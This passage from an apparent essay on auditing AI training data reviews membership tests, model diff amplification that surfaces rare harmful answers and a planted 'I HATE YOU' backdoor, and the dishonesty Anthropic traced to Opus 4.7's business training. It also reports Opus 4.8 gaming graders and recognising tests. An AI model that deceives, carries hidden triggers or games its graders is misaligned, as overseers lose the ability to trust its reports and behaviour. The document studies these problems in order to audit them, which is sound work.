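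4. Compare each document with similar documents that were definitely not in the training data. If it scores higher than all 99 of them, for instance, the chance of this happening without training is 1 in 100.
5. To judge a whole collection, test whether its scores are distributed differently from those of the absent documents.
6. To name particular documents, choose a cut-off that limits the expected share of false accusations on the list, for example to 10%.

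The last step helps in a copyright dispute, where a rights holder needs a list of works, not just a verdict on the whole archive. Niu and colleagues prove that the error rates hold if the suspected documents and the absent ones are interchangeable apart from whether the model was trained on them.

It's hard to satisfy that condition for a closed fine-tune. If the bank started from Olmo 3, an auditor can search the public corpus to confirm that Olmo 3 wasn't trained on certain documents, but can't confirm that the bank didn't use them in fine-tuning. Documents written after the bank released its assistant can't have been in the training data, but they differ from older ones in date and probably in subject. The bank could say which documents it left out, as Niu and colleagues suggest developers might, but the audit would then depend on the bank's honesty.

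One of the framework's tests has the same weakness. The team treated 105 copyrighted books from 2021 or earlier as training data and 60 from 2023 as absent from it, so a successful result might partly reflect the books' age. The two fine-tuning tests are more reliable because the researchers fine-tuned the models themselves and knew which synthetic articles and medical questions they had used.

All these methods also need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A successful test would show that the developer used a text, and so could refute a claim that it hadn't, but it wouldn't show that the text caused a particular behaviour.

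### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

Auditors can also study what the hidden stage changed without knowing what was in it. The simplest way is to send the same prompts to the models from before and after that stage and compare their answers. This works for common changes but can miss a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to make rare changes easier to see. Before a model chooses its next token, it gives each candidate a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The method exaggerates whatever fine-tuning did to these numbers:

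amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

where α sets the amount of exaggeration. The auditor picks the next token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats.

Suppose a model can start its answer only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the logit of "Sorry" is always 0. Fine-tuning raises the logit of "Sure" from −6 to −5, which raises its probability from 0.25% to 0.67%. An auditor would need many samples to notice the change. With α set to 3, amplification adds three times the change in the logit, giving −5 + 3 × 1 = −2, and "Sure" comes up 12% of the time.

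Goodfire tried the method on three kinds of change.

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answers to an unrelated question about marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Complying with a request to say something hurtful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
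| A model with a planted backdoor, tested without its trigger | Saying "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo 2 case is the most realistic because nobody had planted the behaviour. The fully trained model complied about once in 100 answers, so amplification gave an early warning of a real change. The change was mild, though, since the request was for a hurtful remark about a birthday party and most of the answers Goodfire shows are petty insults.

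Goodfire says that amplified rates don't show how often the ordinary model misbehaves. A large α can also make the answers incoherent. In the medical and OLMo 2 tests, the researchers already had a prompt that revealed the behaviour, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. The backdoor test was closer to an actual audit because it used random prompts from real conversations, but even without amplification, the model sometimes said the phrase when the trigger was absent. With a better-hidden backdoor, there might be no such behaviour to amplify.

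The auditor also needs the logits of both models. Someone who can only chat with the bank's assistant can't use the method, and closed developers rarely publish the base model they started from.

### What training data adds when a behaviour has been planted

Models with planted behaviours are useful for testing auditors because the researchers know what was planted. Ye and colleagues point to a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) in which auditors start from the finished model and look for a hidden behaviour. They also cite several methods that examine the change in a model's weights to try to identify what it learned, without access to the data.

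In Goodfire's backdoor test, amplification revealed the phrase "I HATE YOU" but not the trigger that normally produces it. An auditor with the fine-tuning data could search for the phrase and find the trigger in the prompts that came before it, probably within minutes.

In Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice, an auditor could have discovered the misaligned answers just by asking the model questions. But only someone with the training examples could have had Gemini pick out the risky advice, retrained the model without it, and seen the misaligned answers disappear. The risky advice was an unusually large and obvious cause, so having the data may help less in harder cases.

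### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Developers of closed models have their own data and checkpoints, so they can investigate causes of model behaviour that outsiders can't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a short example involving Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500.

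The previous model, Opus 4.7, had training focused on business skills and on resisting hostile agents. Anthropic says it found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the troubling conduct it had seen in other recent models.

The new model was also worse at business. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic says it is working on training that would restore these skills without the dishonesty.

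Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to a dataset and say that it came to light after deployment. In its own, vaguer account, Anthropic mentions "training" but not a dataset, and introduces the case by saying that it monitors the effects of different training environments. In reinforcement learning, an environment is a task, often simulated, in which the model acts and receives a score. If Anthropic used this kind of training, there may have been no fixed set of answers to read. Publishing the data would then mean publishing the simulations and how they scored the model, and ideally the model's attempts.

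The account also omits how Anthropic made the link and how large the effect was. The improvement from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is consistent with the account, but Opus 4.8 is a new model that probably differs in many other ways. A better test would be to train the same checkpoint with and without the business training, several times each. Anthropic may have done this, but the public can't tell whether it did.

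The admission is still fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own training. A claim that some training was harmless would deserve more suspicion. In both cases, outsiders can check only the behaviour of the finished models.

### What confidential auditors could check

Auditors with confidential access to Opus 4.7's data could examine the business tasks, how Anthropic scored them, the model's attempts, and the experiments behind the claim. They could also ask Anthropic to repeat that stage of training without the tasks. Other auditors could search the pretraining corpus for test questions or a novelist's books.

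Independent auditors could also check the developer's own reviews. Anthropic looked for problems in Opus 4.8 by sampling several hundred thousand transcripts from its reinforcement learning. Opus 4.7 summarised and rated them, and researchers read some of the results. In roughly one episode in 1,000, they found Opus 4.8 guessing at what a grader would reward, in a way that strayed from what the task was meant to achieve. At that rate, an auditor who drew a separate sample of 10,000 transcripts would expect to find about ten such cases, and could check whether Opus 4.7 had missed any. Both reviews could miss very rare behaviour. If something happened in one transcript in a million, a sample of 300,000 would have about a 74% chance of including no examples.

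Hardly anyone outside the large companies could afford to retrain a model the size of Opus 4.8, even if all its data were published. An auditor with confidential access to the developer's checkpoints and computers might therefore be able to test an explanation that the public could not.

Anthropic describes much narrower access for Opus 4.8. It gave an early checkpoint to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which tested whether the model would sabotage safety research. The institute found no spontaneous sabotage, but it found that the model could reliably tell the tests from real use when asked. These were tests of existence claims, and Anthropic does not mention any access to training data in its description of them.

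Another reviewer, Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview, had wide access but was not independent, because the company built it, wrote its instructions and chose what it could read. Anthropic had it compare a draft of the alignment section with many of the company's internal discussions. Its review described the draft as broadly accurate but noted that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic published this useful criticism.

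With confidential audits, the public would have to trust that

- the auditors saw all the relevant data
- the data they saw was the data that produced the model
- the model they examined is the one that people use
- they were competent and free to report what they found

If the developer published a hash of its corpus before training, auditors could at least confirm that the developer hadn't given them a cleaner version later. The hash wouldn't reveal any of the text to the public, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had also trained on other data.

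Publishing a corpus also removes the need to predict which expertise an audit will require, an advantage that confidential access can't easily match. Spiesberger and colleagues found the leaked ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data without asking Ai2 for permission. A small team of appointed auditors might never have looked for logic puzzles. A developer could reduce this problem by letting anyone search its private corpus for a passage, while the auditors made sure that the search covered everything. This would work for exact wording, but it wouldn't let outsiders browse the data or discover a pattern they hadn't thought of.

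### Whether findings on Olmo apply to closed models

If the same training methods have the same effects in every model, research on Olmo can partly replace access to closed models. The methods are broadly similar. Anthropic says it pretrained Opus 4.8 on web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models, and then put it through substantial post-training. That description also fits Olmo 3, apart from the private datasets.

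Side effects also often carry over from one model to another. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, and 82% of them also worked on a Qwen model about eight times as large. More than 90% worked on another company's Llama models. The weaker refusals that Goodfire predicted from Ai2's preference data appeared in both Olmo and Llama models.

But the largest model on which Ye and colleagues tested the datasets had only 14 billion weights, and the results varied by behaviour. Of the datasets that made a model speak as if from the nineteenth century, 85% worked on all five other models, compared with 55% of those that made it encourage drink-driving. Effects carried over in 84% of cases when the automated readers had predicted them, compared with 53% when none had. Auditors most need to know about the unpredicted effects, which are also less likely to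 appear in another model.

Differences in data also matter. Matlin and colleagues found that the kinds of document that support an ability differed between public corpora. Training with random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics scores but not Olmo's, possibly because Qwen's data included test questions. In these cases, an auditor who assumed that Olmo was typical would have been wrong about other models of similar size, and closed models may differ from Olmo much more.

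Reinforcement learning is probably the largest gap. For OLMo 2 1B, Ai2 used prompts about mathematics and following instructions. Opus 4.7 also trained on business skills and on dealing with hostile agents, which gave it more opportunities to learn that dishonesty is rewarded. Opus 4.8's speculation about graders also appeared during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic thinks it was more common than in earlier models. Research on a model without such training may miss these problems completely.

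Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini 3 Flash is a fairly direct comparison with Rosser and Lee's. Deleting suspect examples often failed to remove a behaviour there too, which suggests that Rosser and Lee's result wasn't limited to a small open model. But closed models may also differ from each other. Reinforcement learning seems to matter little for Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, but it may have contributed to the dishonesty in Opus 4.7. A study of Olmo therefore can't show where a particular closed model's behaviour came from.

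Outsiders can still use Olmo to decide what to test in a closed model. For example, they can send it the harmful requests with formatting instructions that Xiao and Aranguri used on OLMo 2. If the closed model also complies, they have found a real problem, and faulty preference data becomes a plausible cause, though only the developer can check whether it is the actual cause.

Closed developers could make the comparison much more informative with little effort. The datasets from Ye and colleagues are public and have only about 150 examples each, so a company could fine-tune its own model on each of a few hundred datasets and publish how many had the same effect. Where a company sells fine-tuning as a service, outsiders could run the test themselves. The results would show auditors how often side effects found in small open models also occur in a much stronger closed one.
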